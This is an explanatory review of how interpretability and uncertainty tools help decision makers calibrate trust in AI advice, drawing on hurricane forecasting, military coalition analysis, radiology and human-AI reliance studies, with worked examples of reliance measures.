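# Making AI Interpretability and Uncertainty Tools Usable for Decision Makers

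## Why decision makers must judge an AI system's advice quickly

AI decision-support systems analyse data and give a person a forecast, classification or recommendation. The person remains responsible for the resulting decision, such as a diagnosis or a storm warning. All such systems make mistakes, so users have to work out which outputs to act on. To help them, researchers have developed interpretability tools, which show why a system produced an output, and uncertainty tools, which estimate how likely that output is to be wrong. Both come mostly from AI research, and how much they help the person making the decision has to be assessed separately.

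In October 2025, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center had to decide what to tell Jamaica about Hurricane Melissa, and one of their sources was an AI model in its first season of use. A week before landfall, forecast models differed on where the storm would go (Michigan Public, 2025). The new model, from Google DeepMind, correctly predicted both the path and the Category 5 intensity, the top of the hurricane scale. Freedman reported for CNN that it made the forecasters unusually confident that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. According to the developer's own post (Google DeepMind, 2026), the Center then forecast for the first time that a storm with Category 1 winds would reach Category 5.

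The model was right, but nobody could have known that a week ahead. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett cautions against judging a model by a single storm and says traditional models did better in other cases. He also says researchers are still working out how to show forecasters why an AI model gives the answer it does.

### Models, explanations and two kinds of uncertainty

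Here, a model is a program that has learned patterns from past cases. Most current AI weather models learn from decades of worldwide observations how pressure, wind and temperature vary together, then apply those relationships to today's atmosphere. The output is what the model returns for a new case. An explanation is information for a person about why the system produced that output. For a chest X-ray, it might be a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions that contributed most to a finding.

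Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty arises from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, as in a coin toss, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty arises from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. An image classifier should show high aleatoric uncertainty for a photograph that resembles its training images but lacks the detail needed to tell one class from another. It should show high epistemic uncertainty for a type of object that was absent from its training images. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) write in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that machine learning researchers long treated uncertainty as almost the same as probability. They connect the newer interest in separating the two kinds with practical applications and safety requirements.

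A worked example by Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, puts numbers on the difference. A commander has to choose between three routes. For each route the system divides a total of 1 between "safe", "dangerous" and a remainder, *u*, for what the evidence leaves open:

*b*(safe) + *b*(dangerous) + *u* = 1

Before any observations arrive, the system rates Route A 0.78 safe, 0.20 dangerous and 0.02 open. It has a good deal of evidence about this route, and the evidence points to a real but modest danger. After one set of observations, it rates Route C 0.54 safe, 0.37 dangerous and 0.09 open. Route C is now more likely to be safe than dangerous, but its open share is more than four times as large as Route A's, which a single probability of safety would not show. Kaplan and colleagues give two causes for a large open share, *u*: rare events, for which the training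 data hold few examples, and inputs that a neural network (a model built from layers of simple numerical units) cannot interpret.

If the uncertainty is epistemic, the commander has reason to set the output aside and look for another source. If it is aleatoric, more cases of the same sort will not help, and the commander must either accept the risk or find a different sort of evidence. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) notes that one kind can turn into the other when the measured features change. For example, two vehicles may look identical from the side, however many side views the model is trained on. An overhead camera may remove the ambiguity, but the model then needs overhead examples to learn from.

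### The fields that study the user

Several disciplines study what happens after the output reaches a person. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) design computer systems and study how people use them. They might ask whether a doctor should see the heatmap before or after forming a first opinion. Human factors specialists study how people perform with machines and procedures, and design systems to fit human abilities and limits, including limits on attention when the workload is high. Psychologists study how people perceive, judge and choose. One of their findings is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgement. Social scientists study groups and institutions, including who is held responsible for a mistake and how a profession comes to accept a new instrument.

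In practice the fields overlap. *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* draws on interviews with 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service about how they judge new AI guidance. The risk communication team at AI2ES, a US institute for research on trustworthy AI in weather and climate, combines training in atmospheric science and decision analysis. The team studies, among other things, what leads people to trust such systems.

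### Rapid trust calibration

The hurricane forecasters had help that many decision makers lack. The Center and its partners tested the AI tools before using them for operational decisions, and forecasters gained experience over the season and had a full set of older models for comparison. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) considered people in a future military coalition who may have no such preparation.

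A coalition can form quickly in response to a threat, and it may operate on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks at once. Its sensors and software belong to different countries. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Braines and colleagues, 2019), argued that this is itself a reason to want explanations, since an analyst may depend on a partner's system.

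Tomsett and colleagues list four conditions that make AI hard to use in such an operation:

1. The coalition may collect large amounts of data, but it lacks the time and resources to clean and label them all for retraining its models.
2. The situation may change dramatically, so that new data drift away from the old.
3. Adversaries may manipulate data to confuse the AI systems and, through them, the decision makers.
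4. The network may be slow and unreliable. AI services therefore run on low-power devices spread across it, and the set that an analyst can reach changes with location, the state of the network and the priority of other tasks.

Scarce labels, drift and deception all make the data a model now receives less like the data it learned from. Engineers call inputs that differ from the training data "out of distribution", and nobody can guarantee a model's performance on them. The shifting network creates a different problem for analysts, who keep encountering services they have never used.

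People usually learn a tool's faults by working with it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues, whose 2019 work the paper draws on, called this learning the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. But a coalition analyst may have trained on one service and then have to use another. Experience with a familiar service can also mislead, because the service may fail where it didn't before once its inputs change. And if every decision is high-stakes, learning by trial and error is too risky. The analyst must immediately match their trust to what the system deserves, and do so again for each new case. Tomsett and colleagues named this rapid trust calibration.

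Parts of the future scenario that Tomsett and colleagues described in 2020 have since become real. *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines the Maven Smart System, which gathers and displays military data. NATO's version received initial security accreditation in six months, while accreditation on US networks can take 18. The report still lists a lack of trust, both in coalition partners and in the technology, as an obstacle. According to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, all 32 NATO members have access to Maven, but it is relatively new and some officers prefer their old methods. A common platform removes some of the difficulty that Tomsett and colleagues foresaw, since everyone can train on the same one, but probably not all of it, because Maven accepts added applications from a range of sources. The networks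 are also still not dependable. An August 2026 Atlantic Council report tells US forces to expect jamming and cyber attacks, and warns that training has fallen behind the technology.

### Two vehicles and two failures

In the paper's main example, an analyst is assessing enemy activity, and a neural network identifies types of enemy vehicle from a partner's camera. The network learned to sort images into categories, but the analyst wants to know how great a threat the vehicles pose. Vehicles with very different capabilities may look alike, and the network has no information about capability.

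The camera picks up a vehicle and the network classifies it. The analyst opens the explanation, which highlights the camouflage pattern. She knows that the enemy uses several patterns and does not limit any of them to one type of vehicle, which the network's developers may not have known. She concludes that the classification may be wrong, and she learns something about the network that she can use in later cases.

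Then a second vehicle appears in a new camouflage pattern. The analyst does not know that the enemy has begun to use it. No training image contained the pattern, so the network returns its classification with high epistemic uncertainty, a sign that she should not trust it. An explanation alone could have misled her. The network represents each image as a point in an internal space of features, and the position of an image this unlike the training data has no reliable meaning. An explanation computed from that position may be confusing or empty, and may still look ordinary.

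The first vehicle's camouflage was familiar, so an uncertainty estimate might have stayed low even though the network's answer was wrong. The estimate might also have risen, because, as Tomsett and colleagues note, epistemic uncertainty can come from an unseen combination of known features as well as from a new feature. They suggest that telling the analyst which of these caused the uncertainty could lead to different lines of inquiry, though in 2020 researchers had barely begun to work on such explanations.

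The paper calls the scenario somewhat contrived. It assumes that the explanation is accurate, and that the analyst has time to open it and knows enough about camouflage to learn from it. Even then, the explanation only gives her a reason to doubt the network's answer. A network that relies on camouflage will sometimes name the right vehicle, and she cannot tell from the highlighted pattern whether it has done so this time.

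### What the paper claims

Tomsett and colleagues argue that AI systems should supply both explanations and estimates of uncertainty. According to *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a research summary from DAIS, the programme behind the work, explanations show users what a system knows, and uncertainty estimates show what it does not know. The researchers acknowledge that engineers could not yet supply either reliably. Some methods for explaining a neural network after the fact had failed basic checks. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty depended heavily on the assumptions built into them, and it was hard even to define a test of whether they were correct.

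The authors also write that technical methods, however good, will be "useless unless they can be made accessible and useful to humans", and they conclude that AI researchers must work with specialists in HCI, psychology and social science. The quoted statement is hard to dispute, but the need for collaboration is a separate claim. Someone could agree that the tools must be usable and still expect engineers to build them alone.

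The paper is a Perspective, a journal article that argues for a position. It reports no experiment, and no analyst assessed the two vehicles with and without the tools. It also had little evidence to draw on about how epistemic uncertainty affects decisions, since the survey it cites, by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, had found no systematic studies. The wider programme did study users. DAIS reports that they preferred explanation by example for images and audio, and for text preferred LIME, a method that estimates which words affected the output. These preferences do not show that the explanations improved anyone's decisions. Later evidence from medicine gives some reason for caution about the first claim taken alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but three of them also linked reliance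 to problems such as automation bias, particularly when explanations seemed highly reassuring or time was short.

### Radiologists and emergency officials

Tomsett and colleagues expected the same problem in hospitals. An explanation would let a radiologist compare the system's reading with expert knowledge in each case. Epistemic uncertainty would reveal gaps in the model's training when a hospital's patients differ from those whose images it learned from.

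*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand and 10 AI experts about systems that read chest X-rays. The radiologists valued heatmaps and confidence levels most. One AI expert warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heatmap marks the right place, so a doctor who takes one as support for the other can go wrong. The radiologists had learned the systems' typical errors, such as flagging nipple shadows and heart-monitor leads as disease, by using them. Each had worked with such systems for four years and read about 31 chest X-rays a day. A doctor in a first post or a hospital with newly installed software starts without that experience, and one senior radiologist thought that new graduates were more likely to accept the output without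 question. These are people's accounts of their own habits, and the study did not measure whether the habits led to better diagnoses.

Emergency officials have even less chance to practise. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) draws on workshops and interviews that the policy programme Aspen Digital held with 49 people from 37 organisations in the United States. More than half of local emergency agencies there have at most one full-time employee, so an official may have no colleague to check a doubtful output. Participants feared misjudging a key sign among large amounts of incoming information, and then acting wrongly or failing to act. Some already use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for research and incident planning, at times through personal accounts. Managers worried that less experienced staff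 would miss the models' errors.

Staff turnover makes slow learning even harder. One manager told Greenberg and Anderson that his jurisdiction had built a capability years before but no longer trained on it as it once had, so the people who really understood it were those who had taken part in earlier preparation. An AI tool that officials open only in a major disaster could lose its experienced users in the same way, and the next official to use it might be seeing it for the first time during a flood.

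## Trust, reliance and what it means to calibrate them

An official who opens a flood-forecasting tool for the first time during a flood may act on its forecast whether or not she believes it, and the forecast may be right or wrong in either case. Researchers use four terms to distinguish these things. Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust for a given task in given conditions. Trust is a person's belief that the system's output is correct or useful for the present purpose. Reliance is what the person does with the output, chiefly whether they follow it. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because the person can tell the difference.

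### Where the four come apart

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. Lee and See reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* (2004) and adopted a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this sequence, a person's beliefs about a system lead to an attitude towards it, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Lee and See call the attitude trust and the action reliance. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they have to ask about trust or infer it because it is a state of mind.

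People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew kept trusting it and did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them.

Trust and reliance don't always go together. Suppose the flood official distrusts the tool because its developers never tested it on a river like hers, but she has ten minutes to decide on an evacuation and no other forecast. She follows it anyway. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI systems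 as shallow in their reasoning, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, yet relied on them heavily. Lee and See mention the reverse case, in which operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

A radiologist may trust a chest X-ray system because it has nearly always been right, and therefore accept its finding when it mistakes a nipple shadow for disease. Her trust may match the system's average record exactly, but her reliance in this case is inappropriate. If she had accepted a correct finding just as unthinkingly, the patient would not have been harmed, but her reliance would still have fallen short of the strict definition of appropriate reliance because she could not have told the correct finding from the false one. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that a system is good, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a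 warning from earlier reviews against treating observed dependence as trustworthiness.

Schemmer and colleagues describe an older, less strict definition of appropriate reliance, from Wang and colleagues in 2008. Under that definition, if automation is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, always following the automation is appropriate. Whether the person can do better than always following it depends on the kind of errors it makes. If the errors are random, the person can't tell from a case whether the automation is wrong, and the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is right more often. If the errors are systematic, as when a network classifies a vehicle by its camouflage, someone with the right knowledge can catch some of them, and the person and the automation together may outperform either alone.

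### Trust calibration and model calibration

Engineers call a model calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. This is a property of the model, whereas trust calibration is the process of a person adjusting their trust to match the system's trustworthiness. A doctor can ignore or misread the percentages from a perfectly calibrated model. She can also learn that a badly calibrated model overstates its confidence, and discount it accordingly.

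Even a person who reads confidence percentages correctly may get little help from them in the cases that matter. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before making a final choice. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players correctly answered nitrogen, and they kept that answer after one agent said carbon with 93% confidence and the other said nitrogen with 87%.

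If the players had followed the higher confidence score, they would have lost the points. Across the tournament, when humans and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the agents' reported confidence worked about as well as chance. Disagreements are where a confidence score needs to help, because agreement leaves no decision to make.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe how well trust matches trustworthiness using three properties. They define calibration as the match between a person's level of trust and the system's capability. A person overtrusts the system when trust exceeds its capability and distrusts it when trust falls short. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and it is poor when large differences in capability barely change trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system, such as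 one function or mode, or to a particular moment.

Suppose an image classifier is right on 90% of daytime pictures and 50% of night-time ones. An analyst who receives equal numbers of each believes it is right 70% of the time, whatever the light. Her trust is correct on average, but she trusts the classifier too little by day and too much by night. Her resolution is zero because her trust does not change with the classifier's accuracy. If she expected 72% by day and 68% by night, her resolution would still be poor, because she would have noticed the difference but greatly underestimated it. Now suppose she knows both figures but adjusts her trust only after several mistakes at dusk. Her resolution is good, but her trust lacks temporal specificity because it follows the change in conditions too late. The rapid trust calibration that Tomsett and colleagues called for depends heavily on resolution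 and specificity, because trust that is correct only on average is of little use for judging a single output.

In the quiz tournament, players could show both kinds of specificity. A team could mute an agent, which stopped it from answering on its own, and still read its suggestions on later questions. Players could therefore distrust an agent's judgement of when to answer while valuing its knowledge. They were worse at judging when to mute. Gor and colleagues compared each decision to mute with what an ideal player would have done knowing in advance how the agents would perform. Only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the agent had lost the team points. Muting still helped eight of the nine teams.

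Lee and See also group the bases of trust into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An accuracy record gives a person information about performance, and an explanation gives information about process. People draw conclusions about one from the other, and those conclusions can be wrong.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

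*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. Some of the best-known evidence comes from accidents. Lee and See cite the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty and the crash of an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into the ground. Such accidents show that deference sometimes ends in disaster, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because investigators do not study the voyages and flights on which a crew noticed the fault and corrected it.

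Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when following it would help. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Losing some trust after a mistake is reasonable, but avoiding an algorithm more than its record warrants is aversion. Raees and Papangelis also cite 2019 work by Logg, Minson and Moore, who reported that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible because the 2015 result concerns people who have seen the algorithm fail.

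The same people can make both kinds of error within half an hour. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Among participants who received no explanations, those who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one about 28% of the time. When they started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they kept their own about 70% of the time. A warning to be more sceptical might have led them to accept wrong advice less often, but it would probably also have led them to reject right advice more often.

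Neither figure cleanly measures a bias. Participants judged only 55.5% of the reviews correctly on their own, barely better than guessing, so many of the right answers they abandoned were lucky guesses. People may also keep an answer simply because they have already given it. To show an aversion to algorithms in particular, researchers would need to present the same advice as coming from a human and see whether people accept it more often.

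The expert quiz teams made far fewer such errors. Gor and colleagues report that the teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer, and that wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7% of cases. But when one of the two agents repeated the team's own wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Neither "under-reliance" nor "over-reliance" describes this well, because the players rejected correct advice from one agent partly because the other had agreed with them.

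### Measuring reliance case by case

To separate the two errors, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures. Both require the person to answer before seeing the advice.

*Relative AI reliance* = cases in which the person switches to the right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

*Relative self-reliance* = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

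Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance each run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both. The hotel-review participants without explanations scored 0.30 for relative AI reliance and 0.72 for relative self-reliance. A design that only makes people more willing to follow advice will tend to raise the first score and lower the second. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reported a similar pattern, with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance when explanations included examples.

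Raees and Papangelis found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies measured only whether the person ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view. The remaining two used Cabitza and colleagues' "dominance" view and examined whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

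The views can classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all right. The traditional view counts this as appropriate reliance, and the dominance view counts it as beneficial reliance. The appropriateness view leaves it out, because nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference. It also leaves out cases in which the person and the AI both start wrong and the person then finds the right answer. This loses information, because the quiz teams found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the team nor the AI had started with it.

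All three views depend on a known right answer, so they suit tasks like diagnosing a patient or identifying a vehicle type better than the personal and moral advice that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines, where there may be no single correct choice. Requiring a first answer also changes the task, because someone who has already committed to a judgement may treat advice differently from someone who sees the advice from the start.

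### A hundred cases

A correct average level of trust is not enough. Suppose a person and an AI system each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 80 right and the person gets 70 right, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 56 questions, only the AI on 24, only the person on 14 and neither on 6. Because each question has only two possible answers, they disagree on the 38 questions that exactly one of them gets right. The person's final score depends on which answer they choose for those 38.

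If they always follow the AI, they score 80. If they instead follow it in a random 80% of disagreements, because they know it is right 80% of the time, they get 80% of the 24 cases where only the AI is right and 20% of the 14 where only they are right. Adding the 56 cases that both get right makes 78, so matching their reliance to the AI's accuracy does worse than always following it. The 80% is also the wrong figure for disagreements, where the AI is right in only 24 of 38 cases, or 63%. But following it in a random 63% of disagreements lowers the score further, to about 76.

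Now suppose the person can partly tell good advice from bad. They switch to the AI's answer in 80% of the 24 cases where only the AI is right, and keep their own in 70% of the 14 cases where only they are right. They score 85, and would score 94 if they could tell every time. The person who scores 78 has the same relative AI reliance, 0.8. The seven-point difference comes entirely from relative self-reliance, which is 0.7 for the person who scores 85 and 0.2 for the person who scores 78.

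The example also shows a weakness of the traditional view, which can count people as following or rejecting advice they never read. A person who never looks at the AI's answers is still right in 56 of the 80 cases where the AI is right, and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. By the traditional count, they follow 70% of the right advice and reject 70% of the wrong advice, but their relative AI reliance is 0.

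### Relying too much or failing to tell cases apart

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, take this reasoning further. They define the reliance level, γ, as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

They then compare the person's actual score, *B*, with three scores for an imagined rational decision maker:

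- *R*₀, the baseline, is the score from always going with the AI or always with the person, whichever is better. In the example it is 80.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the best score from choosing case by case with all the information available. If that information is enough to settle every disagreement, it is 94.
- *R*ᵐ is the best score for a rational decision maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.

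The shortfall then splits into two parts, each expressed as a share of the possible gain from combining person and AI:

Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. The person who scores 85 follows the AI in an average of 23.4 of the 38 disagreements. A rational decision maker who followed it equally often would do so only in the 24 cases where the AI is right, and would score 93.4. Of the nine missing points, 0.6 therefore come from how often the person follows the AI, and 8.4 come from failing to tell when it is right. The table shows the same calculation for each policy in the example, with losses kept in points for easier comparison.

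| What the person does when they disagree with the AI | Follows the AI in | Right out of 100 | Points lost to reliance level | Points lost to poor discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0% | 70 | 24 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 80 | 14 | 0 |
| Follows it in a random 80% | 80% | 78 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Follows it in a random 63% | 63% | 76.3 | 0 | 17.7 |
| Switches in 80% of the 24, stays in 70% of the 14 | 62% | 85 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
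| Tells every case apart | 63% | 94 | 0 | 0 |

The person who follows the AI in 63% of cases, chosen at random, has the ideal reliance level but the lowest score of anyone who uses the AI.

Guo and colleagues use the distinction to explain a contradiction in earlier research. When a person working with an AI scores lower than the AI alone, researchers conclude that people should have relied on it more. But when they count errors, they often find that most came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people relied on it too much. The person who follows a random 80% of the AI's advice appears to rely on it both too little and too much. They accept wrong advice in 11.2 cases and reject right advice in only 4.8, yet they would gain two points by following the AI every time. If they could learn to recognise its errors, they would do better by following it less often.

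Guo and colleagues found the same thing when they reanalysed an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. Participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together outscored either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but found that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, instead of adjusting their overall trust.

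Their reanalysis of a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, found a design flaw. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting the human answer, so no explanation could have made the pair much better than the AI alone. Telling people the model's accuracy still reduced discrimination loss more than showing them heatmaps did, and reliance loss was similar under both.

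The size of these losses depends on how much the benchmark assumes a perfect reasoner could know. For the main results, Guo and colleagues treated each case as if its details revealed who was right. This sets the highest possible benchmark, so some of the measured loss may come from errors that nobody could have spotted. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark and report that their conclusions held. In the hundred-case example, if the AI's errors were random and the person had no other clue, the benchmark would drop from 94 to 80, and always following the AI would be the best anyone could do.

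*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it did not detect a difference in how explanations affected people's likelihood of following right and wrong advice. When an AI is usually right, people can improve their score by following it more often, without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

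### What has helped people rely appropriately

The 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, report mixed results from attempts to improve reliance. The reviewers coded seven as showing a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect. The helpful measures included a second opinion and cognitive forcing designs, which make people think before they accept advice, for example by having them answer first. The reviewers mostly list explanations based on examples or influential features under "no effect". They also list showing the AI's uncertainty there, but cite only one study for it. Harder tasks and a poor first impression of the system made reliance worse.

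These counts of studies do not show how large the effects were. The participants also limit what a hospital or a military staff can learn from the studies. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI. About half acknowledged that their participants had no relevant expertise or little at stake. A crowd worker who cannot tell a fake review from a real one has little knowledge to help catch an AI's mistake. A radiologist has more, so tools that failed with novices might work better for her, though experience could also make her too sure of her own first reading. Gor and colleagues found that their most skilled teams were especially likely to keep a wrong answer once an agent had confirmed it.

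### Whether trust questionnaires predict behaviour

Many studies ask people how far they trust a system, often by having them rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a scale from 1 to 7. Questionnaires are easier to run than studies that observe decisions, and the answers predict reliance to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who gave higher ratings on a scale of trust and intended reliance followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it.

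*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low", so more trusting people did not necessarily depend on automation more. A person's general disposition to trust may even be a misleading guide to how they will use automation. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which, under one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

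*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale, developed by McGrath and colleagues, that responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. The scale is therefore useful for tracking trust, but people may lack the time to act on their intention, or may be wrong to rely on the system. The review also cautions that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgement.

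In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to right advice, but also more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. Both associations were statistically significant but very small, with standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05 for the two reliance measures. Higher trust went with following the AI more in general, rather than with following it in the right cases. A single trust rating at the end of a session covers all 16 reviews, so it could hardly show whether trust rose when the AI was likely to be right and fell when it was not. To learn that, a researcher has to record trust, or the decision itself, for each case.

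## What changes when trust must be calibrated quickly

A radiologist who reads chest X-rays with the same software every day has many chances to learn when to follow it. Rapid trust calibration is instead for people who lack experience with a system, have too little time to decide, or use a system that changes before they can learn it. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

An emergency official using a flood-forecasting tool for the first time lacks experience with it, even if she has all afternoon to decide. She needs information or practice before the flood. A pathologist may know his software well but have only ten seconds for each image. Another briefing will not help him much if he has no time to apply it, and it may matter more whether he sees the AI's answer before or after forming his own. An analyst may have both experience and time, but if fog settles over the cameras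 and her classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, her experience becomes misleading and she needs a signal that conditions have changed. The coalition analyst in Tomsett and colleagues' scenario could face all three problems at once.

### Learning where a system fails

Ordinary trust calibration is slow because people learn from cases. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn where a system's error boundary lies. People learn it more easily when the boundary is parsimonious (a short description covers it) and the errors are consistent instead of random. The number of features that describe each case also matters. A user could learn from a handful of failures that a classifier fails on every night-time picture, but she may never work out that it fails on a third of the night-time pictures taken from a low angle in rain. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026)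 notes that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of error affect people.

Some arithmetic shows how slow the learning is. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a new user checks 20 of its outputs and finds that 16 are right. The approximate 95% margin of error on her estimate is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.175

or about 17 percentage points either way. To bring the margin down to 5 points, she would need to check about 246 outputs. Even then she would have only one overall figure. If she wants separate figures for day and night, in clear weather and in fog, she needs 80 outputs to get the loose margin for each. If foggy nights account for one picture in 20, she must wait for about 400 pictures to see 20 of them.

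The radiologist could check 246 X-rays in eight working days, provided someone told her the right answer each time. An official who uses a tool twice a year would need ten years to see 20 outputs.

This calculation assumes that the user learns only by counting outcomes. A person who understands why a system failed can learn more from a single case. The analyst who saw that the network was relying on camouflage could immediately doubt its answer for other vehicles with the same pattern. Explanations might therefore help people learn faster, but the evidence suggests this depends on whether they find out the right answers.

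In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The original analysis had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

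Berger and colleagues compared the performance of the human-AI pair with that of the better partner alone, measuring the gap in standard deviations. When participants received explanations without feedback, the pair did 0.31 worse than the better partner (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they received both, the pair did 0.30 better, though the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Adding feedback to explanations improved the pair's performance by an estimated 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. They suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use outcomes to check how reliable the AI is.

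The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 of the 172 results that involved explanations. No study compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so something else about the feedback studies may explain the difference. Feedback must also be prompt and accurate to be useful, but a coalition analyst may never find out which vehicle she saw.

### Briefings, worked failures and first impressions

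If a user cannot collect enough cases herself, someone else can collect them and share the results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) describes how developers can test a system and then tell users how it performs on particular subgroups of cases. In one sentence, they could tell the analyst that the classifier is right on 90% of daytime pictures and 50% of night-time ones. To estimate the night-time figure herself to within 22 points, she would need 20 night-time pictures with known answers. However, the reliability of the developers' information depends on their tests, which may not have covered the conditions she faces.

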